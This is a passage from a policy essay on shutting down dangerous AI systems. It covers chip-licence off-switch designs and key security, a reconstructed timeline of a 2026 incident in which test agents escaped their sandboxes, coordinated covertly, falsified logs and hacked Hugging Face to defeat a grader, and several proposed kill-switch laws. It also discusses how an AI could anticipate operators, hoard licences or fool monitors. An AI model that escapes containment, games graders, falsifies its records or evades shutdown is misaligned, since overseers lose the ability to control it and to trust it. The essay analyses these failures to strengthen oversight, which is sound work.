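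Petrie's 2024 design needs no new hardware. It would put the licence check into firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip describes two features the design depends on. The chip accepts only firmware with a valid signature, and it won't go back to an older version. Petrie couldn't establish how much secure memory the H100 has left for recording used licences.

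A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could require a licence or enforce finer rules, such as a limit on the computing power used to train one model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the engineering.

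*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a plain off-switch designed to be very hard to remove. The chip's circuits would include thousands of tiny security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as passing data left or right. Each block would generate a random number and accept only a licence signed for that number, so an old licence wouldn't work. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

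| Proposal | Already in shipped chips | Still only a design | Cost and time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security module (January 2024) | Many of the features, on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia | The hardened module that ties them to a licence | 18 months to 4 years of work by leading firms |
| Licence in firmware (April 2024) | Signed firmware and protection against older versions, on the H100 | The licence check | 3 months for a trial version, 6 for a more robust one |
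| FlexHEG (2025) | Processors and network parts that designers might adapt | The rule-checking processor and an enclosure fit for AI chips | $10 million to $100 million for a version by outside developers |
| Embedded off-switches (2025) | Only the standard circuit components | The blocks and their place in the chip | About 0.5% of chip area, and years to design and manufacture |

Only the flexHEG proposal gives a cost for development. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that building the hardware into all leading chips might take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The hardware might therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years to become effective, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work. A manufacturer that started now would reach that point between 2030 and 2034, although the flexHEG goal was deployment by 2027.

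*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is less optimistic about how much exists. It gives hardware-enabled mechanisms its lowest readiness grade, for technology that lacks even working prototypes, and gives controls applied directly at data centres its highest. The low grade is compatible with CNAS's account, because a chip can have a signature check and secure memory without anyone having combined them into a licensing system. CNAS also says the existing features need hardening before anyone relies on them against a determined opponent.

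Barnett and colleagues add a short list of emergency measures, without costs or dates. Governments would trace which hardware a rogue system runs on, and cloud providers and online banks would check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for the system to spread. If the system stayed in data centres, shutting it down would be relatively straightforward technically. If it reached large numbers of personal computers, the remaining options would be shutting down parts of the power grid, electromagnetic weapons and pervasive cyber weapons. They don't know whether any of this would work. Chip licences wouldn't help much in this case, since they are proposed mainly for data-centre chips.

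### Why prediction matters less

An agent that knows the signature method, the public key and the hour the licence expires still can't sign a new licence, because the private key isn't on the chip. In Petrie's main design for embedded off-switches, the chip holds no secret, and under the flexHEG proposal the whole design would be public. Both therefore satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. Gruetzemacher also recommends hardware-enforced cryptographic authorisation for autonomous systems.

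The chip also stops when a signed file is missing, so nobody has to decide to stop it at the moment of danger. It stops even if the shop's engineer takes forty minutes to answer at night, or if an agent talks her out of acting.

The agent can still predict when the licence will expire and act before then. With the sample licence and a limit of 500 customer records an hour, it could take about 93,000 records before the chip stopped. An expiring licence is far too slow for the leak at three in the morning, so the engineer should revoke passwords or cut off the servers instead. The licence is useful when nobody can find the system or its host refuses to cooperate.

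An agent that foresees a shutdown could also benefit from hoarded licences. Petrie warns that owners might save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, and an agent with access to the owner's stock would benefit in the same way. He proposes requiring proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before it gets more. An unused licence measured in clock cycles also has no expiry date, so a regulator who stops issuing licences can't be sure when every chip will have stopped.

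### Who guards the keys and who renews

Someone who steals the private key can sign unlimited licences, making the off-switch worthless, and someone who destroys every copy disables the chips for good. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, storing the keys in specialised hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key doesn't unlock every chip. Backups protect against destruction, but each is another copy that could be stolen.

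Another protection is to require signatures from several parties. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that any one government in a group could issue, and licences that need a majority or all of them to sign. Suppose there are three regulators, and each has a 10% chance of having its key stolen by a thief and fails to sign in time in 1% of renewals.

| Signatures needed | Thief can forge licences | Renewal fails by accident | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
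| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only regulator's | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| Any one of three | 27% | 0.0001% | 3 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 2 |
| All three | 0.1% | 3% | 1 |

These figures assume that the thefts and the delays are independent. Requiring all three signatures protects best against theft and lets any one regulator stop the chips, which is appropriate for a dangerous AI system, but it also causes the most accidental stops. Requiring two of three is better than relying on a single regulator for both theft and accidental stops, but an AI system trying to keep its licence would then have to win over only two regulators instead of all three.

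Petrie expects that owners could automate most of the reporting and licence entry, and that a regulator could sign requests from approved chips immediately. This would reduce paperwork, but it would bring back the weakness of the train driver who acknowledges warnings by reflex. If a computer grants every request, the chips stop only when a person decides to intervene. That person will know that a refusal also halts everything else running on those chips, and an AI system that takes this into account can predict that she will hesitate.

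Petrie and Aarne suggest granting each licence only after auditors have received evidence that the owner has used the chips as agreed. If the evidence were missing, the chips would stop without anyone having to order it. The evidence must come from a source that the AI system can't edit, or the system could use a false log to get the licence renewed.

Petrie thinks the regulator should probably not be the chip manufacturer, which would have a commercial reason to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) assigns the job to a national regulator or a treaty body.

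### Old chips, tampering and outages

New hardware doesn't change the chips that companies have already bought, so Petrie proposes a firmware update for them. Governments could require owners to install it, or make it a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Chips could then prove that they run the new version. The update would not reach smuggled chips whose owners want nothing from the manufacturer.

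Petrie and Aarne reply that old chips stop mattering as newer ones replace them. That holds for training the most advanced models, which is what their estimate covers. But an escaped agent only has to keep running, and could do so on chips that no leading developer would still use for training.

The technical proposals discuss tampering more than any other objection. Petrie concedes that the firmware version is open to physical attack, though he expects attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. An attacker normally needs to find only one weakness, but to defeat the embedded blocks he would have to disable most of the thousands of blocks without breaking the chip. A flexHEG enclosure could destroy the chip when someone opens it, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

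These designs mainly guard against people, such as those running a clandestine project with a billion dollars and access to the chips. An AI system in a rented data centre would need a person to alter the hardware, so if the data centre's owner wants the system stopped, physical tampering is a smaller worry than it is with smugglers. The system would more plausibly target the software that requests licences, the people who approve them and the computers that hold the keys.

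A break in the mathematics would be worse, because it could let an attacker forge licences for every chip that uses the same signature method. For the embedded version, Petrie proposes mixing blocks that use different methods, including some that should withstand quantum computers and some that compare stored secrets without cryptography.

Tolerating outages is harder to reconcile with a quick stop. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a lost connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. But a chip can't distinguish a lost connection from a refusal, so one that can run for a week without contact can also run for a week after the regulator has refused to renew its licence.

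A power failure creates a further difficulty because the embedded blocks start with an allowance of zero, so every chip needs a new licence before it can work again. A hospital that dispatches ambulances with an AI system would have to keep its fallback running until the licences arrived.

### A switch that governments could misuse

A government that issues licences could switch off the computers of a foreign rival or a domestic critic. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have significant potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several major states to approve its rules, which should make it difficult for one state to use them for its own political ends. They also argue that states convinced of the danger will try some kind of oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs could make that oversight more private and transparent.

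A second safeguard, likened to a "bill of rights", is a minimum set of permitted uses that no authority could revoke. A chip without a licence could still run small jobs, or particular models that the authorities had approved as safe. This protects owners but weakens the off-switch. If the permitted jobs turn out to be enough to run a dangerous agent, withholding licences won't stop it. Nobody could reliably correct the mistake afterwards, because owners could refuse the update.

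CNAS rejects the related charge that such mechanisms need a secret "back door" into the hardware, since a chip can check a licence without revealing what it computes. However, the embedded version must send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers with each request. Petrie admits this may be a concern for data centres that keep their machines disconnected from outside networks, because the same channel might carry stolen data.

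### US law and the chip makers in late 2026

American lawmakers have so far concentrated on locating chips. The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in May 2025, would require chipmakers to include a way to verify where their chips are, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill was meant to stop smuggling to China. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips as a physicist, had told Reuters that he planned a bill that would also prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

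That second part would have come close to a hardware kill switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that took the opposite approach. The draft avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left limits on chip performance to a later study.

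The bill was close to becoming law on 4 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed the day before to attach this bill and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that leave the country.

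The industry's public and private positions seem to differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for confirmation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that location checks in software are "technically feasible to develop", and adds that working prototypes already run on H100 chips.

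Nvidia has since taken a step in this direction on its own, announcing on 30 November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. As Faisal describes them, both the software and the bill would help the authorities find chips, but neither would stop a chip from running. Knowing where the chips are would still help anyone who had to shut down a data centre.

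## Carrying out a stop: OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Chip licences are still a proposal, but companies already have to stop AI agents without them. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives the time of most events, often to the minute, so it shows roughly how long each step of the shutdown took.

### From the first sign to the last checkpoint

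The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They got around their isolation, exchanged messages through an internal service that supplies software packages, and eventually attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

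*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three reviewers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
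| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No stop |
| 27 June | A security alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | An outage, then signs that agents had administrator control of the package service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
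| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the test that day, and had blocked all new runs by 20 July |
| 23 July | – | Reported that all work with the model family had shut down |
| 29 July | One more checkpoint from the same family | Shut it down |

OpenAI did nothing deliberate to end the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

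### Where the time went

A stop prevents a particular harm only if detection, decision and execution together take less time than the agent needs to do the harm. Verification comes afterwards, and until it is complete, the operators don't know whether the stop worked. This is the time budget for the July incident.

| Link | From | To | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | First known command run on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July, 16:07 | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | 7 days 20 hours |
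| Decision | The alert | Staff begin stopping runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Execution | Staff begin stopping runs | Full block on new runs, by 20 July | 6 to 30 hours |
| Verification | The block | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | About 9 days |

The boundaries are rough because the five and a half hours also include the investigation that connected the alert to ExploitGym. Counting from the break-in, detection and verification took far longer than the decision. But OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble about 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in. Counting from the alert on 27 June, it took 22 days to reach a decision to stop the test. Delay in the decision therefore did the most harm, because this was the only step at which staff already had evidence and could still have prevented the attack.

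The staff on call in June had some excuse, because in a test of hacking ability, agents scanning a network look much like agents doing what they were asked to do. But the responders knew more than an on-call engineer usually does. They had traced the scanning to the right test and found that its agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network.

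A company can have all the evidence it needs for a stop without any one person having all of it. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication, although one team had observed such activity in May and others had found the board in June. The two counterterrorism task forces in the Fort Hood case had a similar problem.

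Stopping a single run in June also probably wouldn't have been enough. After the July outage, staff took the package service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw that had given them administrator control. They resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 12:06 a.m. The repair closed the route the agents had used, but the new agents still had a reason to look for another.

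During the break-in, OpenAI had working detectors that it hadn't connected to this test. It already used monitors that read the chain of thought of many of its agents, and it offered customers an automatic reviewer for risky actions. OpenAI later ran this reviewer on a set of records from the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions. Extending the existing monitoring to this test might have saved most of the eight days.

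### Why verification took nine days

The shutdown that OpenAI reported on 23 July was incomplete. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main research model and the models derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down another checkpoint that had received little traffic. OpenAI doesn't explain how its staff missed this checkpoint. A rarely used copy is easy to overlook because it produces few alarms and has few users to notice that it is still available.

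Staff also had to remove what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, they deleted 22 administrator accounts created by models and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Ending the runs alone would have left these in place for later agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had already found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access.

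The company with the online shop could prepare by listing every copy of its agent and every account the agent has opened, so the engineer can check each one after a stop. As with revoking credentials, this misses anything that isn't on the list.

### Whether the agents predicted their operators

The agents made many predictions, but few were about people. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but reasoned only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by humans. OpenAI also reports little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the software that graded the tasks.

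After reading the published paper about ExploitGym, the agents expected a scorer to go through their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. This was their most important prediction, and it was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to defeat the check they expected. Many had the right answer days before the end and could have passed by submitting it.

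They also tried to forecast when their working environments would reset, but failed. One agent posted a time for the next reset on the message board, and others soon showed that it was wrong. The large waves of resets on the night of 10 July surprised them. Another agent, after losing access to a service, concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover, apparently without considering that someone had blocked its access.

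In one possible exception, an agent considered keeping a method off the message board so that the wider group wouldn't use it and cause the service to fix the flaw. Wijk and colleagues think this may have been an indirect reference to how people would respond. They also found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, but no agent did so.

This evidence has some weaknesses. The reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained action records that agents had falsified. All the examples the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors, though the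 two statements may refer to different logs.

If the agents mostly ignored their operators, the incident was a fairly easy test of OpenAI's shutdown procedure. The agents' heavy use of the package service crashed it on 4 July, which led to the investigation the next day, and their conspicuous use of credentials caused the alert on 19 July. A system that could predict what staff would notice might have avoided both. It might also have predicted that staff would accept network scanning as a normal part of a hacking test. Such a system could probably have kept going for longer under the July 2026 procedures.

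### Thirteen hours, thirty minutes and Knight Capital

At Hugging Face, the agents began by running code on a single compromised worker, a server process that handles data, and gained administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI has since set a target for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the target is for the staff they page to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity within another 30 minutes.

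The targets add up to an hour, which would leave almost 12 of the 13 hours for detecting the attack and carrying out the pause. If they had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the activity by 13:03. Instead, staff began to stop the test at 17:37. In the meantime, an agent read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents then took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48.

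However, to pause the right work by 13:03, staff would have needed to know what it was, and they only later connected the alert to ExploitGym. If they hadn't known by the deadline, they could have paused everything in the affected environment, though this would have disrupted other research more. The one-hour limit also starts only when a monitor finds something, so it would have made no difference from 11 to 13 July, when no monitor raised an alarm.

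OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been ample time. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the monitoring may do less well in the next incident. The monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning, which AISI has found they increasingly don't need to do.

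An hour is too long for faster harms. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update caused the US trading firm Knight Capital to send millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Staff could have met both of OpenAI's target deadlines and still paused the program about 15 minutes after those losses. Even with instant notification, the firm would have lost about $270 million during the 30 minutes of checking for a false alarm, assuming the losses built up evenly.

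Knight's program didn't predict or resist anyone. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alarms and staff didn't act on them. During the 45 minutes, engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and they made the losses worse by removing the new software from the servers where it was working properly. Stopping all orders before looking for the cause would have been safer. An automatic limit on the size of the firm's positions could have done this before anyone understood the fault.

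### What OpenAI changed

Under the 30-minute rule for suspicious activity, a run pauses by default when staff are unsure. In June, the on-call staff asked whether the run had to stop, and it continued because they had no clear reason to stop it. Had the new rule been in force on 27 June, it should have led to a pause, because the scanning was real. But staff could still have called the alarm false on the grounds that scanning is normal in a hacking test. The rule therefore depends on OpenAI's planned list of severity triggers, which is meant to settle such cases in advance.

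The second deadline matters because staff can receive an alarm on time and still take too long to act on it, as happened in the separate OpenAI case that Rein links to. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations when nobody answers a page, but that would not help when staff answer and then delay deciding what to do.

OpenAI is also building tools that can halt evaluations across the whole company by type of work, type of agent or task. With these tools, a responder who suspected ExploitGym could stop every run of it with one order. But the tools can only find work that carries the right label, so they might miss a forgotten checkpoint, as the search in July did.

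OpenAI also plans to define who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. It doesn't say in its technical report who will hold these powers. According to the report, responders who are paged can end the experiments concerned, which resembles the arrangement in which one person can order a stop. OpenAI leaves open the important question of whether a manager could overrule them.

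The long-term aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, with milder responses for less serious ones. Removing the human decision would save up to 30 minutes per alarm. Automatic stops triggered by false alarms are easier to accept for an internal evaluation, which the company can usually run again, than for a service that customers rely on. But automation wouldn't have shortened the two longest delays in the July time budget, because software can't respond to an attack that no monitor detects or stop a checkpoint that nobody has listed.

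### Criticism from Congress and outside reviewers

Members of Congress began asking about the response within days. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote on 31 July that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". On 10 August, a letter published by Representative Casar's office asked for the logs and raised the possibility of negligence.

OpenAI replied at the end of August but didn't provide the logs. It pointed to its published reports and told the lawmakers that it was building automated shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient and objected that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after the warnings of 27 June and 5 July. The objection is accurate for June, but OpenAI told the outside reviewers that it paused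 a number of evaluations in July before approving their restart.

Casar also asked about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. He said OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied them. If the reports are true, the gap in detection was worse than it appears from the published timeline. A week later Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation. He called it reckless to keep testing after detecting rogue behaviour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

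OpenAI has conceded part of this. Its technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post it published the same day says they "should have". OpenAI also admits in the blog post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Neither document says why the on-call staff advised against stopping on 27 June, or whether anyone more senior reviewed that advice.

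The public account of how staff decided on the stop and carried it out still comes from OpenAI itself. As outside reviewers, Wijk and colleagues examined what the agents did and why, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its investigation and its planned reforms. Casar criticised the limits on their access, and in a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) expressed concern about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. The reviewers praised OpenAI, however, for letting them in early and for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

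METR has since proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). These researchers could also ask the people on call what they knew and why they let the run continue, if the company included those questions in the investigation.

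OpenAI did show that it was willing to accept a longer stop. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold at the end of August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked the company in October to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight exists.

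## Preparing for a stop ordered by a government

The twenty House Democrats could only ask OpenAI to keep its pause, because Congress has not given any official a specific power to order one. Several politicians want to create that power. Klaassen and Frazier say the public supports them, citing a poll, taken after the summer's incidents, in which half of US adults wanted a pause in AI development. The European Union already has a power of this kind.

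| Rule | What a government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after an incident | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (US) | Suspend training, internal use or release to prevent a catastrophe | Not law |
| EU AI Act | Have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | In force since 2 August |
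| California's recommendations | Order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Not law |
| UK amendment | Shut down data centres, and hold drills for doing so | Rejected by the government |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The online shop is far too small to qualify, but the developer of a model that the shop rents might.

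Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the homeland security secretary would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspending a pattern of use is probably the hardest, because the developer has to recognise the pattern, such as scanning other companies' networks, in live traffic across all its customers' accounts.

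The bill leaves "shut down" undefined. Training isn't on the list, so an order probably couldn't halt it. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup. Moving to a backup matters most to a hospital that uses a rented model to dispatch ambulances, because an order to the developer would stop the hospital's service too.

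The secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, which could include interference by a person
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
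- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission

Only the second kind requires harm, so the government could act early if it learned of an incident early. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

Before giving an order, the secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. After receiving the order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of its activity), notify operators and users, and confirm that it had complied. Government inspectors would check compliance through an audit, telemetry or a visit.

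That check is one of the bill's strengths. An inspector with a list of every copy might have found the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July. But OpenAI might not have faced a penalty, because the bill excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that received a mistaken order could therefore wait a week for its first answer. It would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in a federal appeals court in Washington.

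Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violations such as lacking the required abilities, and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The larger penalty is about fifteen days' revenue for a company that earns the minimum of $500 million a year from the system, but less than one day's revenue for a company that earns more than $7.3 billion. A company that large could still lose less money by keeping the system on. The secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

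At the end of November, Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise, the bill lapses in early January and its sponsors have to introduce it again. By then Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, which should improve the bill's chances.

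### Acting before the harm

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on overseeing advanced AI. Under section 8, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act before any incident occurred, but only if the danger was present or impending.

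The threshold for harm is higher than in Lieu's bill. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The July break-in involved that kind of conduct, but it would have met the test only if officials had expected harm on this scale.

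The secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on preliminary evidence. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after finding that the risk was still imminent. Each order would have to state why it was issued, what the developer could do to remove the risk, and when the secretary would revoke it. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and models trained on it. To comply, a developer would need a record of which models descend from which, and OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint suggests that such a record may be hard to keep.

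A developer that violated an order could be fined $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison might deter an executive who would treat a company fine as an ordinary expense. But section 8 doesn't explicitly require developers to build the ability to stop a model, or officials to verify that developers have stopped it. The two bills would complement each other, but section 8 would be the government's only means of suspending a model because of imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly referred to section 8. A short amendment to Lieu's bill could add that reference.

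The FRONTIER Act hasn't passed either. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed.

### Europe, California and Britain

The Next Web reports that since 2 August, the European Commission has had the power to make a company limit access to a general-purpose model in the EU, take it off the market there or recall it. The public doesn't know whether the Commission has used this power, because its AI Office publishes nothing on the subject. A provider that serves its model over the internet could comply by refusing requests from the EU, but the model would keep running elsewhere. Recalling weights that people have already downloaded would be much harder, since the provider doesn't control their machines.

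It is also unclear whether the EU rules cover internal models. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, but this duty may not have applied to the model behind the July attack, which OpenAI says was internal and never on the market. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would avoid this uncertainty by covering internal use.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September that revived a kill-switch idea he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), took effect immediately but imposes no shutdown duty on companies. It gave a state agency until 16 November to make recommendations, including on a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify.

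The agency consulted four outside experts, and Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They call for companies to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and for the state to have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

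None of this binds a company until the legislature acts, and members can't propose new bills until they return on 7 December. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

The UK amendment would have dealt with data centres directly and with drills, which the American bills lack. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the government rejected calls for a kill switch. The full headline places the superintelligent systems in the United States. There is still a case for a national power, even though closing a British data centre can't stop a system in Virginia, because a dangerous system may well be running in Britain. Practising a shutdown there would show whether officials know whom to call. They would also need the site's staff to turn off the backup generators.

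### If the system can foresee the order

An AI system could learn from the published law when a government can order a stop. By Kerckhoffs's test, this shouldn't matter as long as the developer can still cut off its own servers. However, the order would go to the developer and depend on the same shutdown mechanisms, so it would add authority but no new way to stop the system.

A government order helps most when a company can stop its system but is unwilling to. A system that has learned to rely on its developer's reluctance to lose revenue would also have to predict an official who doesn't bear that loss. If the company has lost the ability to stop its system, the threat of a fine doesn't restore that ability. Lieu's bill addresses this problem by requiring companies to have the ability in advance. California's recommendation would also require them to demonstrate it.

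Timing is the larger weakness. If a law had made OpenAI's alert of 27 June reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after the break-in began. A 48-hour deadline would have expired on 29 June, twelve days before the break-in, giving the government a chance to understand the report and decide on an order beforehand.

Lieu's bill might not have made the alert reportable, because it excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The model's unreleased status may not matter, since the bill defines a covered system by its computing cost, and OpenAI sells other models that could bring the company under the law. The testing exclusion is a bigger obstacle. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which arguably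 no longer describes agents that have reached another company's servers, but it doesn't define "other structured testing", so that phrase could still exclude the incident. Congress could resolve this by covering any incident whose effects extend beyond the test.

Some of the procedures would also warn the system. Under section 8, the secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too imminent. An agent that can read the company's email could learn of the order from that notice. Lieu's bill requires that users be notified once there is an order, but not before the company stops the system. An operator should therefore stop the system before notifying users, and keep the government's messages on a channel that the system can't read.

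The bills mainly set out who decides. Lieu's bill also specifies what a company must be able to do, but leaves the method to voluntary standards, which the government would have up to 180 days to publish. The mandatory rule is due after 90 days, so companies might need to have the ability for three months before they receive official advice on how to build it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post from November, objects that the American proposals assume somebody will recognise the emergency. This criticism is fair, especially when the AI system itself supplies the evidence. Inspections under Lieu's bill let officials check independently whether the company has carried out the order, but they come after the decision. The secretary could subpoena documents beforehand, but that takes time and the documents may be based on the agent's own log.

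### Who could misuse the power

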